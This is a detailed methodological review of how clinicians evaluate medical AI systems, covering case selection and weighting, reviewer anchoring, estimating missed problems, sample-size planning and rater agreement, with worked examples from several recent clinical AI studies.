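Decision2Care is an AI agent for emergency and intensive care that assigns probabilities to a set of named options instead of writing out its reasoning. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three intensive care clinicians review its predictions of death for 72 cases. The cases came from 8,570 entries in eight disease groups, and a patient with two of the diseases could appear twice.

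The researchers chose cases by disease, source database, whether the patient had died within 90 days, and whether the agent had predicted this correctly. As a result, the agent was wrong in 33 of the 72 chosen cases (46%), compared with 26% of all entries.

Each clinician first read the records available eight hours after the patient arrived, a median of 124 per case, and estimated the chance of death without seeing the agent's prediction. This took a median of 3.4 minutes. The clinician then spent a median of 1.2 minutes judging the agent's prediction and its choice of records to read.

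In the 72 cases, the agent had correctly predicted 21 of 40 deaths (53% recall) and 18 of 32 survivals (56% specificity). These rates are only slightly better than chance because the researchers chose how many right and wrong predictions to include.

Bao and colleagues therefore also weighted each case by the number of entries it represented. They measured performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

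| AUROC for death within 90 days | 72 cases, raw | 72 cases, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.628 | 0.844 |
| Clinician 1 | 0.655 | 0.867 |
| Clinician 2 | 0.741 | 0.888 |
| Clinician 3 | 0.637 | 0.822 |

The clinicians' scores rose too, so the cases the agent got wrong were often hard for people as well. At least two of the three clinicians were also wrong in 20 of those 33 cases. The raw comparison is still biased against the agent, because the researchers selected cases for the agent's mistakes and not for the clinicians'. Clinician 2 was clearly better than the agent on the raw figures, but after weighting, the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

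Because hospital records showed who had died, Bao and colleagues could check the weighting against the full set of entries. The agent's AUROC was 0.849 on the full set and 0.844 on the weighted sample. For death within 30 days the difference was larger, with 0.871 on the full set and 0.903 on the weighted sample. A review of treatment advice seldom allows such a check, because nobody knows the right answer for the cases that reviewers haven't read.

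The close match at 90 days may also be partly luck, because the effective sample size was only 14.6. Patients with traumatic brain injury made up 4,009 of the 8,570 entries but only ten of the 72 cases, so each case represented about 400 entries on average. Patients with several serious injuries also had ten cases, but each represented only about 14 entries. These differences between diseases would by themselves reduce the effective sample size to about 36. The rest of the reduction comes from choosing cases by outcome and by whether the agent was right.

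The effective sample is too small for the review to establish that the agent is as good as the clinicians. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent predicted death as well as the clinicians did, but the weighted 90-day results are compatible with an AUROC anywhere from 0.15 lower to 0.05 higher than that of the clinicians' average prediction. The small effective sample partly explains why the comparison showed no clear difference.

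Weighting also can't represent a type of case that nobody reviewed. The four selection criteria allow up to 64 combinations, or strata, and two of the strata that contained patients had no reviewed case. Those two strata held 77 entries, less than 1% of the total, so they could barely change the overall result. Missing 77 entries would matter more in a claim about a single disease, since the smallest disease group had only 104.

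The clinicians' opinions of the agent come from the unweighted sample. They rated its prediction as at least defensible in 84% of their 216 reviews, with individual clinicians ranging from 69% to 93%. Since the sample contained an unusually large share of wrong predictions, the figure for ordinary cases could well be higher. In 91% of reviews, they found that the agent had read every essential record.

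### Failures that a random sample would miss

Enrichment is worth these complications when the aim is to learn how a system fails. Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and had a clinician judge how much harm each would cause if somebody followed the advice without checking it. Only one was potentially severe. The system recommended immediately stopping verapamil for a 76-year-old woman with heart failure. The system was right that verapamil is risky in heart failure, but she was taking it to control her heart rate, so her doctors needed to consider a safer replacement first.

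Only 17 of the 200,000 patients met the indicator for this combination. A random sample of 300 would have had a 2.5% chance of including at least one of them. To include one on average, the researchers would have needed a random sample of nearly 12,000 patients, which would have taken about 2,900 hours to review at 15 minutes each.

Another failure involved a 27-year-old woman with severe obesity who took a combined contraceptive pill. The system advised her to stop the pill and then discuss alternatives, which would have left her without contraception in the meantime. The indicator for this combination matched 34 patients, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 5% chance of including one. In both cases the system identified a real problem but recommended a dangerous response. A developer needs only one such case to learn that the system should plan the replacement before stopping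 a drug.

Reviewers can also find errors faster by selecting cases where the AI's answer has little support. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a model that works out which treatments formed a cancer patient's first, second and later lines of therapy. Physicians first review the cases where the model's answer has the least support from physicians' earlier decisions on similar cases. In simulations, reaching a remaining error rate of 5% took 46% less review than with random selection, and 28% less than with selection by the model's own stated confidence. Because physicians see the doubtful cases first, the error rate among the reviewed patients would overstate the error rate for the whole group.

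Choosing difficult cases may also have affected how often each kind of failure occurred in the NHS study. Normand and colleagues attribute 153 of the 178 failures to poor use of context and 25 to factual errors. The largest categories were acting too confidently on uncertain information (51) and applying standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient (49). The researchers deliberately included many complicated patients, and frail patients with several diseases give a system many more chances to misapply standard guidelines. In an ordinary practice, factual errors could make up a larger share of the failures.

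## Can reviewers find what the AI missed, and does seeing its answer sway them?

To calculate recall, reviewers need a list of everything the AI should have recommended. An expert can write the list before seeing the output, but may leave out good advice they didn't think of, which makes the system look worse than it is. If the expert instead grades the output and adds whatever it left out, they may overlook the problems the AI missed, making the system look better than it is.

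### Writing the list first or adding to the output

For a single output, the two methods can take about the same time. Suppose a clinician needs 12 minutes to read a record. Writing a list then takes five minutes and comparing one output with it takes two, for a total of 19. Grading the output and adding omissions takes six minutes after the reading, for a total of 18. A written list saves time when there are several outputs per case, because each extra one adds two minutes instead of six. It saves more when reviewers assess a new version of the system months later, since a clinician without a list would have to read the record again.

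Dhiman and colleagues give this as a reason for using their fixed list of 66 breast cancer interventions. Grading free text meant reviewing 24 outputs, from two models and two prompts on six cases. The fixed list needed only six sets of correct answers, which the researchers could reuse for any number of models. But two experts each labelled all 66 interventions for every case, so they made 792 judgements before settling any disagreements.

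The choice of method also changes the scores. Suppose an expert lists ten pieces of advice for a patient. The system gives six of them plus five others, and a reviewer who reads those five accepts four. Against the original list, precision is 55% (6 of 11) and recall is 60% (6 of 10). Adding the four accepted suggestions to the list raises precision to 91% (10 of 11) and recall to 71% (10 of 14). The expert may have forgotten those four, or considered and rejected them.

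Adding only one system's suggestions to the list can also make a comparison unfair. A rival system that gave the same six pieces of advice, but none of the four additions, would have a recall of 43% (6 of 14). Both systems would have had a recall of 60% (6 of 10) on the original list. A fair comparison therefore requires reviewers to consider every system's extra suggestions.

### When advice doesn't match but isn't wrong

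For the free-text outputs, Dhiman and colleagues had experts compare each proposed intervention with the cancer team's plan. If an intervention didn't match, they recorded whether it was real or invented, and whether it could still be appropriate for that patient. They also listed anything in the plan that the model left out.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model directly for a treatment plan, and in the other they told it to reconstruct the team's reasoning first. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

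| Model and prompt | Precision against the team's plan | Extra advice judged appropriate | Precision if appropriate extras count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, direct | 27% | 78% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, direct | 29% | 68% | 77% |
| Local model, reasoning first | 44% | 53% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, reasoning first | 42% | 47% | 69% |

Which prompt looks better depends on how precision is defined. Both models matched the team's plan more often with the reasoning prompt, but a larger share of their advice was acceptable with the direct prompt. With only six cases, some of these differences could be due to chance.

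(The paper's supplement defines the share of appropriate extras differently, dividing by all appropriate interventions. That can't be right for the first row if advice that matches the plan counts as appropriate. It would require about 96 appropriate extras in every 100 proposals, when only 73 were extras. The table uses the definition in the main text.)

The team's plan is a strict standard because it came from a recorded discussion, in which the team may not have mentioned every reasonable option. The experts' judgement is more lenient because they decided, with the suggestion in front of them, whether it could be appropriate, not whether they would have recommended it. The true precision probably lies between the two columns.

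Recall is uncertain too. The share of the plan that a model matched and the share it omitted should add up to 100%, but for the local model with the direct prompt, both were 33%. Perhaps the experts counted partial matches as neither matched nor omitted. If only the listed omissions counted as misses, the model's recall would be 67%.

### What anchoring does to a reviewer

Anchoring, the pull toward an answer already seen, overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice without checking it properly. A reviewer can accept bad advice, which raises the system's apparent precision, or overlook a problem because the system didn't mention it, which raises its apparent recall.

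In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of seeing an AI's answer. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

Without the countdown, the AI's estimates reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the effect on clinical decisions was less favourable. One kind of genetic test requires at least 25% of the cells to be tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of that threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. The AI moved experts the opposite way only 29 times.

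Among experts with the same first estimate, final estimates were 4.4 points higher when the AI's estimate was ten points higher. The difference was 4.1 points without the countdown and 4.8 with it, so hurried reviewers may be more easily swayed. Anchoring may not explain the whole difference, because the AI was often close to the truth. Experts who reconsidered a case without the AI would also have moved some estimates toward its answer, but no group repeated the task unaided to measure that shift.

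### Testing the NHS study's estimate

In the NHS medication study, the clinician could see the system's output while grading, and Normand and colleagues tried to estimate how much seeing it had affected the results. They ran the system ten times on each patient. If it flagged a patient once, it flagged the same patient again 96.4% of the time, but if it left a patient unflagged, it left the patient unflagged again only 62.9% of the time.

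If the clinician's verdicts did not depend on which run was shown, another run should agree with them about as often as the graded run did. Normand and colleagues applied the 96.4% to the 206 patients with a problem and the 62.9% to the 71 without one, which gave an expected agreement of 87.8%, compared with the 95.7% they observed.

However, the system had flagged 12 of those 71 patients, so the 62.9% doesn't apply to them. For those 12, another run would agree with the clinician only if it dropped the flag, which happened 3.6% of the time.

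| Clinician's verdict and graded output | Patients | Chance that another run agrees | Expected agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem, flagged | 206 | 96.4% | 198.6 |
| No problem, not flagged | 59 | 62.9% | 37.1 |
| No problem, flagged | 12 | 3.6% | 0.4 |
| Total | 277 | 85.2% | 236.1 |

The corrected figure is about 85%, which widens the gap from eight percentage points to about ten.

Most of the disagreement comes from the 59 unflagged patients. Another run would have flagged about 22 of them, yet the clinician found no problem in any of the 59. The same clinician confirmed 206 of the 218 flags shown on the screen, so it seems unlikely that they would have rejected all 22 of the others if they had seen them. If half of those 22 flags were right, the system's recall would be 95% instead of 100%.

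The clinician did find omissions in patients the system had flagged. The unflagged patients may have had fewer problems, but seeing a "no action needed" output may also lead a reviewer to stop looking sooner.

The corrected estimate still assumes that the system would repeat right and wrong flags equally often, but it was probably less likely to repeat the 12 wrong ones. If all the dropped flags came from those 12 patients, the expected agreement would rise to about 91%, still five points below the observed figure. Normand and colleagues also give no confidence intervals for the two rerun rates.

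They describe the gap as the minimum effect of anchoring, but that claim is too strong. Some of the influence may have been useful, because a flag can lead a clinician to a real problem they would have overlooked. In borderline cases, the clinician may have found either answer acceptable. The method also works only because the system is inconsistent. If it gave the same wrong answers every time and the clinician accepted them all, there would be no gap.

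### How often experts follow wrong answers

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues shows more directly what happens when an AI is wrong. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions, saw the AI's answer with its cited passages, and could then change their own. Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

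In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of them (35%). When the physician and the AI were both right, the physician changed answers in 6 of 473 decisions (1%). The AI may have made its mistakes on harder questions, where physicians were less sure, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

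Citations seem to have made wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians abandoned their right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one passage supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Some physicians may have rated a passage as supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

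The measured rate of harm depends heavily on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI. The trial's strictest measure of harm counts errors that pathologists made by adopting a wrong AI answer.

| Study | Harmful changes, all assisted decisions | Harmful changes, only where the AI was wrong |
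|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 17 of 92 (18%) |
| Lung pathology | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |

The AI's answers rarely led the pathologists into error, largely because those answers were rarely wrong. The last column is more relevant to expert review because a reviewer's job is to catch the wrong answers.

Experienced reviewers are less swayed by wrong AI suggestions, but they are still swayed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Explaining the AI's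 suggestions may not prevent this either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, even with visual explanations.

A randomised trial in real clinics found less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is good evidence that physicians didn't copy the chatbot wholesale. It is weaker evidence that they kept out its errors, because a few wrong suggestions could enter the notes without making the two sets look different.

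In all these studies, the experts were using the AI to help with their own work. Reviewers who know their task is to find faults may be more sceptical, so the rates above may not apply to them.

### When reviewers also see the reference answer

Reviewers can also anchor on the reference answer or on an automatic grader's verdict. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 questions about cancer care. A program marked each answer correct, partial or incorrect using fixed rules rather than an LLM.

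Two oncologists checked the program's verdicts on 225 answers. For each answer, they saw the patient's details, the reference answer, the model's answer and the verdict. They agreed with the verdict in 228 of 245 reviews (93.1%). Zhang and colleagues estimated that checking an answer takes about two minutes, so each oncologist would need 67 hours to check one answer to every question.

The oncologists were told not to reassess the reference answers, so their agreement with the program shows that it applied those answers sensibly, not that the answers were right. The two oncologists agreed with each other on 22 of the 25 answers they both reviewed (88%), and with the program at least as often. That could mean that the program is accurate or that seeing its verdicts swayed them both. They upheld all nine "incorrect" verdicts in their sample, but with so few, the true error rate for these verdicts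 could be as high as a third.

Zhang and colleagues then had two other oncologists check the reference answers for 80 of the 845 questions that no model had answered correctly. These reviewers didn't see any model's answer. Both judged the reference answer wrong for two questions, and at least one did so for three. Hiding the models' answers removed one source of anchoring, but the reviewers could still see the reference answer, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to notice that a different one would be better. Having them answer some questions before seeing the reference answers would have been a stronger test.

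### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers who search the same records independently can estimate how many problems they both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from estimating animal populations. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 problems, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Together they found 46 different problems (40 + 30 − 24).

The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40 problems, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all problems, the 30 they found imply a total of 50. In general:

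- estimated total = (number found by one reviewer × number found by the other) ÷ number found by both

The estimate is therefore 50 problems, four of which neither reviewer found. If an AI system raised 36 of the 46 known problems and none of the other four, its recall would be 72% instead of the apparent 78%.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 20 shared problems instead of 24, the estimated total would be 60. Reviewers often describe the same problem in different words, so someone has to decide which entries match. Treating two descriptions of one problem as separate problems makes the estimate too high.

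A more serious difficulty is that reviewers tend to miss the same things. The formula assumes that a problem one reviewer missed is no harder for the other to find. If ten more problems depend on a drug interaction that neither reviewer knows about, their lists stay the same. The formula still gives an estimate of 50 problems when there are actually 60. If the system also missed those ten, its recall would be 60%.

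The estimate can also be too low when some problems are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 40 easy problems, of which each reviewer finds 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. On average, each reviewer finds 38 problems, and about 33 of those are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 44, when there are 60. Two reviewers with the same training are especially likely to miss the same problems, so a pharmacist and a physician may give a better estimate than two physicians.

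Showing both reviewers the AI's output creates the same error. Suppose a patient group has 50 problems and the output lists 30 of them, which both reviewers confirm. Of the 20 problems the AI missed, one reviewer finds 10 and the other finds 8, with 4 in common. Applied to their full lists of 40 and 38, with 34 in common, the formula estimates a total of about 45 instead of 50. Applied only to the problems the AI missed, it gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20, which is correct. This correction works only if the output didn't also change where the reviewers looked.

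### The case for letting reviewers see the output

Despite these risks, researchers have good reasons to let reviewers see the output. Normand and colleagues say they gave up blinding to review more patients and study the failures in detail. Zhang and colleagues could cover 69 types of cancer with two reviewers because the oncologists had reference answers to consult and didn't need to be specialists in every type.

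Detailed failure analysis also requires somebody to read the output. A list written beforehand might say only that the NHS patient taking amitriptyline should come off it. The system's advice to stop would match the list, and only a reviewer who read the advice would notice that the change should have been gradual.

Anchoring mostly makes reviewers too lenient, so the failures they report after seeing the AI's output are fairly convincing. The 178 failures in the NHS study are therefore more likely an undercount than an overcount, but the finding that the system missed no patient with a problem needs more caution.

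Reviewers can keep most of the benefits by recording a short verdict before they see the output. The NHS clinician already read each record before opening the output. Recording at that point whether the patient needed action, and why, might have added a minute per case, or less than five hours for all 277. The software should then lock that verdict, because the dermatologists' results show how often a reviewer might otherwise replace a right answer with the AI's wrong one. Comparing the locked and final verdicts would also measure how much the output changed the clinician's mind.

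## How should a fixed number of review hours be spent?

Reviewers can spend an extra hour on more flagged cases, more unflagged cases, or a second reading of cases that someone else has already graded. More flagged cases mainly sharpen the estimate of precision, and more unflagged cases sharpen the estimate of recall. Only a second reading can catch problems that the first reader overlooked.

In the example of 10,000 patients, reviewers read all 1,000 flagged cases and 450 of the 9,000 unflagged ones, which takes about 363 hours at 15 minutes each. They find 10 misses, which implies 200 among all the unflagged patients and a recall of 80%. But they could easily have found six or 15 by chance. Finding 10 is compatible with a total of about 96 to 368 misses, so the true recall could be anywhere between about 68% and 89%.

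Precision has no such uncertainty for these patients, but reading every flagged case took 250 of the 363 hours.

### Moving hours to the unflagged cases

The table shows how the interval for recall narrows as reviewers read more unflagged cases. It uses Tang and colleagues' formula, which gives a slightly narrower interval for 450 cases than the one above.

| Unflagged cases read | Hours | Misses found, on average | 95% confidence interval for recall |
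|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 56 | 5 | 63% to 90% |
| 450 | 113 | 10 | 69% to 88% |
| 900 | 225 | 20 | 73% to 86% |
| 1,800 | 450 | 40 | 75% to 84% |

Each doubling of the number of unflagged cases read narrows the interval for recall by only about 30%, so narrowing it this way soon takes many more hours. It is more efficient to take the time from the flagged cases. If reviewers read a random 300 of those instead of all 1,000, they can read 1,150 unflagged cases in the same 363 hours. The interval for recall then shrinks to 74% to 85%, while the interval for precision is still fairly narrow, at 76% to 84%.

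This works because problems are common among flagged cases and rare among the others. A sample of 300 flagged cases is enough to estimate the number of problems the system caught to within about 5%, while a sample of 450 unflagged cases gives the number it missed only to within about 60%. Reading every flagged case makes more sense when there are few of them, which is the situation Tang and colleagues had in mind, or when those patients need a clinician's attention anyway.

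### How much a clean result can rule out

If reviewers find no harmful outputs in n randomly chosen cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). If a share p of all outputs is harmful, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

If reviewers find no harmful outputs in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they would need to find none in 3,000 cases, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each. A single harmful output in n cases raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 1% to 1.6% for 300 cases.

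If reviewers found no misses among 450 unflagged cases, there could still be up to about 60 misses among the 10,000 patients. The limit given earlier for the same result, 71, is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful output. A reviewer who notices only half of them can rule out only rates above 6/n, so after 300 clean cases the rate could still be as high as 2%. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, which is rarely true of several recommendations for the same patient.

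### Why 800 recommendations can be worth 333

Suppose reviewers grade eight recommendations for each of 100 patients. If the system misreads a patient's kidney function, several of that patient's recommendations may be wrong for the same reason. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), used earlier to measure agreement between raters, can also measure how similar the results are within a patient. It is 0 if results for the same patient are no more alike than results for different patients, and 1 if each patient's recommendations are either all correct or all wrong.

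*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, based on a survey in and around Vermont, gives the standard formula for the information lost. With m results in each cluster:

- design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With eight recommendations per patient and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. The 800 recommendations are equivalent to about 800 ÷ 2.4 = 333 independent ones, and a confidence interval calculated as if all 800 were independent will be about a third too narrow. At the same ICC, the 396 items in the breast cancer study (66 for each of six cases) would be equivalent to only about 28 independent ones.

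Grading more recommendations per patient has a ceiling. At an ICC of 0.2, one patient can never be worth more than five independent recommendations, however long the output is. But grading only one per patient would be wasteful, because the reviewer has to read the record anyway. Take the earlier illustration, in which reading the record and output takes 13 minutes and judging each recommendation takes one. In 35 hours, a reviewer could cover:

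| Recommendations graded per patient | Patients | Recommendations graded | Worth, in independent recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 140 | 280 | 233 |
| 4 | 124 | 494 | 309 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 333 |

Grading all eight is the best of these options, even though each extra recommendation adds less than the one before. The Vermont researchers faced a similar choice. Once a practice had joined, laboratory data from another patient cost little, but interviews were expensive, so they included about 121 patients per practice and interviewed only about 15.

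The ICC is often unknown when a study is planned, and sometimes afterwards too. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* analyzed 1,813 episodes of care with no way to tell which belonged to the same patient. The researchers recalculated their results for ICCs from 0 to 0.5 and for different numbers of episodes per patient, and recorded the lowest ICC at which each finding would lose statistical significance. A study of AI recommendations could do the same. Readers should doubt a finding that is significant only when the ICC is below 0.05.

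### Choosing the number of cases in advance

Tang and colleagues set out a way to decide how many unflagged cases to read before the review begins:

1. Run the system on a fixed group of patients and count the flagged and unflagged cases.
2. Plan to review every flagged case, which gives the exact precision for that group.
3. Estimate the number of misses by adding up the system's own predicted probabilities for the unflagged patients.
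4. For each affordable sample size, calculate how wide the confidence intervals would be for recall and any other important measure. Choose the smallest sample that meets the target for all of them.
5. Draw that many unflagged cases at random, review them, and weight the results.

The width depends mainly on the uncertainty in the number of misses. With U unflagged cases, m of them reviewed, and a share q of the reviewed ones containing a problem:

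- standard error of the number of misses = U × √((1 − m/U) × q × (1 − q) ÷ (m − 1))

In the worked example, the standard error is 9,000 × √(0.95 × 0.0217 ÷ 449), or about 61, so the estimate of 200 misses is uncertain by about 120 in either direction. The term (1 − m/U) shrinks the error toward zero as reviewers get closer to reading every case. Tang and colleagues calculate the interval for recall on a log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points on either side of the estimate, reviewers would need to read about 1,460 unflagged cases, which would take 365 hours.

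The third step is the weak point because adding up the probabilities can make misses look much rarer than they are. A system that has missed a problem has usually given that patient a low probability. If the sum came to 50 misses instead of 200, the planned sample would be only about 890 cases, and the interval would extend 6.6 points on either side instead of five. An LLM's stated probabilities may be even less reliable than those of the statistical model Tang and colleagues used. Reviewing the first 100 or 200 cases and then recalculating the sample size would be safer.

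### Does it help to read the riskiest cases first?

Reviewers may find more misses per hour if they concentrate on the unflagged patients who seem most at risk. Tang and colleagues offer this as an optional step. Reviewers first read a random pilot sample of unflagged charts. The researchers divide the charts into five groups by predicted risk and use the pilot to estimate how often the system misses a problem in each group.

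Neyman allocation assigns the remaining charts in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, so larger groups and groups with more misses get more charts. Reviewers switch to this allocation only if the pilot results suggest that it would reduce the variance of the recall estimate by more than about 9%. Otherwise, they continue to select charts at random. Either way, every patient has a known chance of selection, so the estimates remain valid.

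Tang and colleagues tested this step on the Duke breast cancer records. They simulated 500 reviews for each of three follow-up periods, and each review began with a pilot of 75 charts. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| Recurrence within | Unflagged charts read | True recall | Middle 95% of estimates, random | Typical error, random | Typical error, adaptive | Reviews that switched |
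|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 125 | 63% | 45% to 87% | 13.6 points | 13.7 points | 12% |
| 4 years | 150 | 65% | 49% to 94% | 11.1 points | 10.8 points | 23% |
| 5 years | 175 | 68% | 56% to 85% | 8.0 points | 8.2 points | 46% |

The adaptive step brought no consistent gain. Fewer than 2% of the unflagged patients had a recurrence within three years, so a pilot of 75 charts would contain only one or two misses across the five risk groups, too few to show where misses are concentrated.

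Better information would not have helped much. Even an ideal allocation, based on the true results for every patient, would have helped about as much as reading 8% more charts for the three-year results (10 charts, or about 2.5 hours at 15 minutes each) and 24% more for the five-year results (42 charts, or about 10.5 hours). In simulations where the misses were strongly concentrated among high-risk patients, the adaptive design reduced the typical error by about 4%.

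The bigger problem is that the estimates from random samples have wide margins of error, and choosing charts more cleverly can't make up for a sample that is too small. By the same formula, getting the three-year estimate to within ten points would take roughly 800 charts, a third of all the unflagged patients.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A team may only need to know whether a system is good enough. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang, 2025) describes reviews that proceed in batches and stop once the interval for precision lies entirely above or below a chosen threshold. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every batch would make a false result more likely, so one of the paper's two methods uses wider intervals that allow for repeated checks. The other uses Bayesian credible intervals, which combine a starting assumption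 with the data and are narrower.

They simulated reviews in batches of 100 charts, with a threshold of 75% and simple random sampling. When patients' frailty was unrelated to the results, the average number of charts needed was:

| True precision | Wider intervals | Bayesian intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 160 | 110 |
| 70% | 1,010 | 380 |
| 80% | 890 | 350 |

Reviewers can identify a bad system after one or two batches, but a system near the threshold takes much longer to judge. At a true precision of 80%, Neyman allocation with Bayesian intervals needed 360 charts, again no better than simple random sampling.

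The results were less reassuring when precision differed greatly between frail and healthier patients. True precision was still 80% overall, but about 30% of reviews using random sampling wrongly concluded that it was below 75%. Taking equal numbers from each frailty group and using Bayesian intervals avoided these errors. Hahn and colleagues attribute the errors to greater variability, but differences between groups shouldn't by themselves cause such errors in a simple random sample. The simulation's settings or its reweighting may have contributed, so it would be wise to require a minimum number of charts before a review can stop.

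Teams can also try to shorten each review. In a study of records of intentional self-harm, Wang, Hahn and colleagues combined sampling in batches with language-processing software that reduced the time reviewers spent on each chart. The time saved is useful only if the software doesn't cause reviewers to overlook the passage that would have revealed a miss.

### What disagreement between reviewers means

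All these calculations treat the reviewer's verdict as correct. In the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the limitation reported most often was that human evaluation is subjective. Reviewers interpreted the same criteria differently, struggled to choose between neighbouring points on a scale, or had too little training. Studies also used the same word for different things, such as "usefulness" for relevance, completeness or clarity. Five of the 71 studies did not define the qualities they graded.

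Adding a second reviewer does little to fix a vague review form. If one clinician takes "useful" to mean complete and another takes it to mean clear, averaging their scores mixes the answers to two questions. Rewriting the criteria and testing them on a few cases would take much less time than reading every case twice.

Low agreement can also be misleading. In *CDTD-Agent*, the 30 senior clinicians rated six care plans for one diabetes patient, four from AI systems and two from physicians. Their individual ratings agreed least on whether the diagnosis was consistent with medical knowledge and most on Western medicine treatment.

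| | Diagnosis | Western medicine treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the six plans, out of 5 | 3.70 to 4.33 | 1.37 to 4.07 |
| Standard deviation of the ratings for each plan | 0.66 to 1.13 | 0.51 to 0.94 |
| ICC for one rater | 0.045 | 0.771 |
| ICC for the average of 30 raters | 0.585 | 0.990 |

The clinicians differed from one another by fairly similar amounts on both scales. The ICC was low for diagnosis mainly because all six plans received similar scores, so there was little real difference between plans for the raters to agree on. For treatment, some plans were much worse than others, and most raters recognized this.

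A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the ICC of one rater:

- reliability of the average = k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a study like this would need two raters for treatment and about 85 for diagnosis. The diagnosis figure is very uncertain because there were only six plans to compare. The confidence interval for the ICC ran from 0.009 to 0.259, which corresponds to anywhere from 12 to about 440 raters.

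Hiring 85 experts to separate six similar diagnoses would be a waste. Giving each of the 30 clinicians a different patient, with all six plans for that patient, would be more informative. The number of ratings would stay the same, and each clinician's strictness would still affect all six plans equally, but the results would cover 30 patients instead of one.

### When a second reader is worth more than another case

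Two readings of one case form a small cluster, so the design effect applies to them too. If the ICC between two readers is 0.6, two readings of the same case give as much information as 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25 readings of different cases. The second reading therefore adds only a quarter as much as a new case would. At an ICC of 0.2, it adds two-thirds as much. As long as the readers' errors are random and cancel out, reading a new case is always the better way to estimate an average.

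Research outside medicine mostly favors labelling more items over collecting more labels on each one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of conversations that several people had labelled for emotion. One additional label on an item improved predictions, but a second helped only about a third as much. In simulations with a fixed budget, spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budget levels, and the advantage was clear at 14 of them.

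Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the best balance between items and raters depends on the aim. They simulated comparisons between two models, based on data such as social media comments labelled for toxicity, with budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and one to 500 raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that more items helped most in matching the majority's verdict, while more raters per item, often more than ten, helped most in capturing the range of opinion.

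That exception matters for treatment decisions on which good clinicians differ. A study estimating what share of physicians would accept a recommendation needs many physicians per case. But these simulations assumed that every rating takes the same amount of time. In a clinical review, each new reader has to read the whole record, so ten readers per case would be feasible only for a small set of difficult cases.

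Some clinicians also accept the same advice more readily than others. If their acceptance rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, a result based on one clinician's grades is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, no matter how many cases that clinician grades. Dividing the cases at random among four clinicians halves that uncertainty and still requires only one review per case, although each clinician needs training.

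In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety ratings, and from nine to 20 for toxic comments, when simulations carried each rater's behaviour over from one item to the next. Giving separate batches to separate groups of raters also increased the variance. When two systems are compared, the same clinician should therefore grade both outputs for each case, so that a strict or lenient grader affects both equally.

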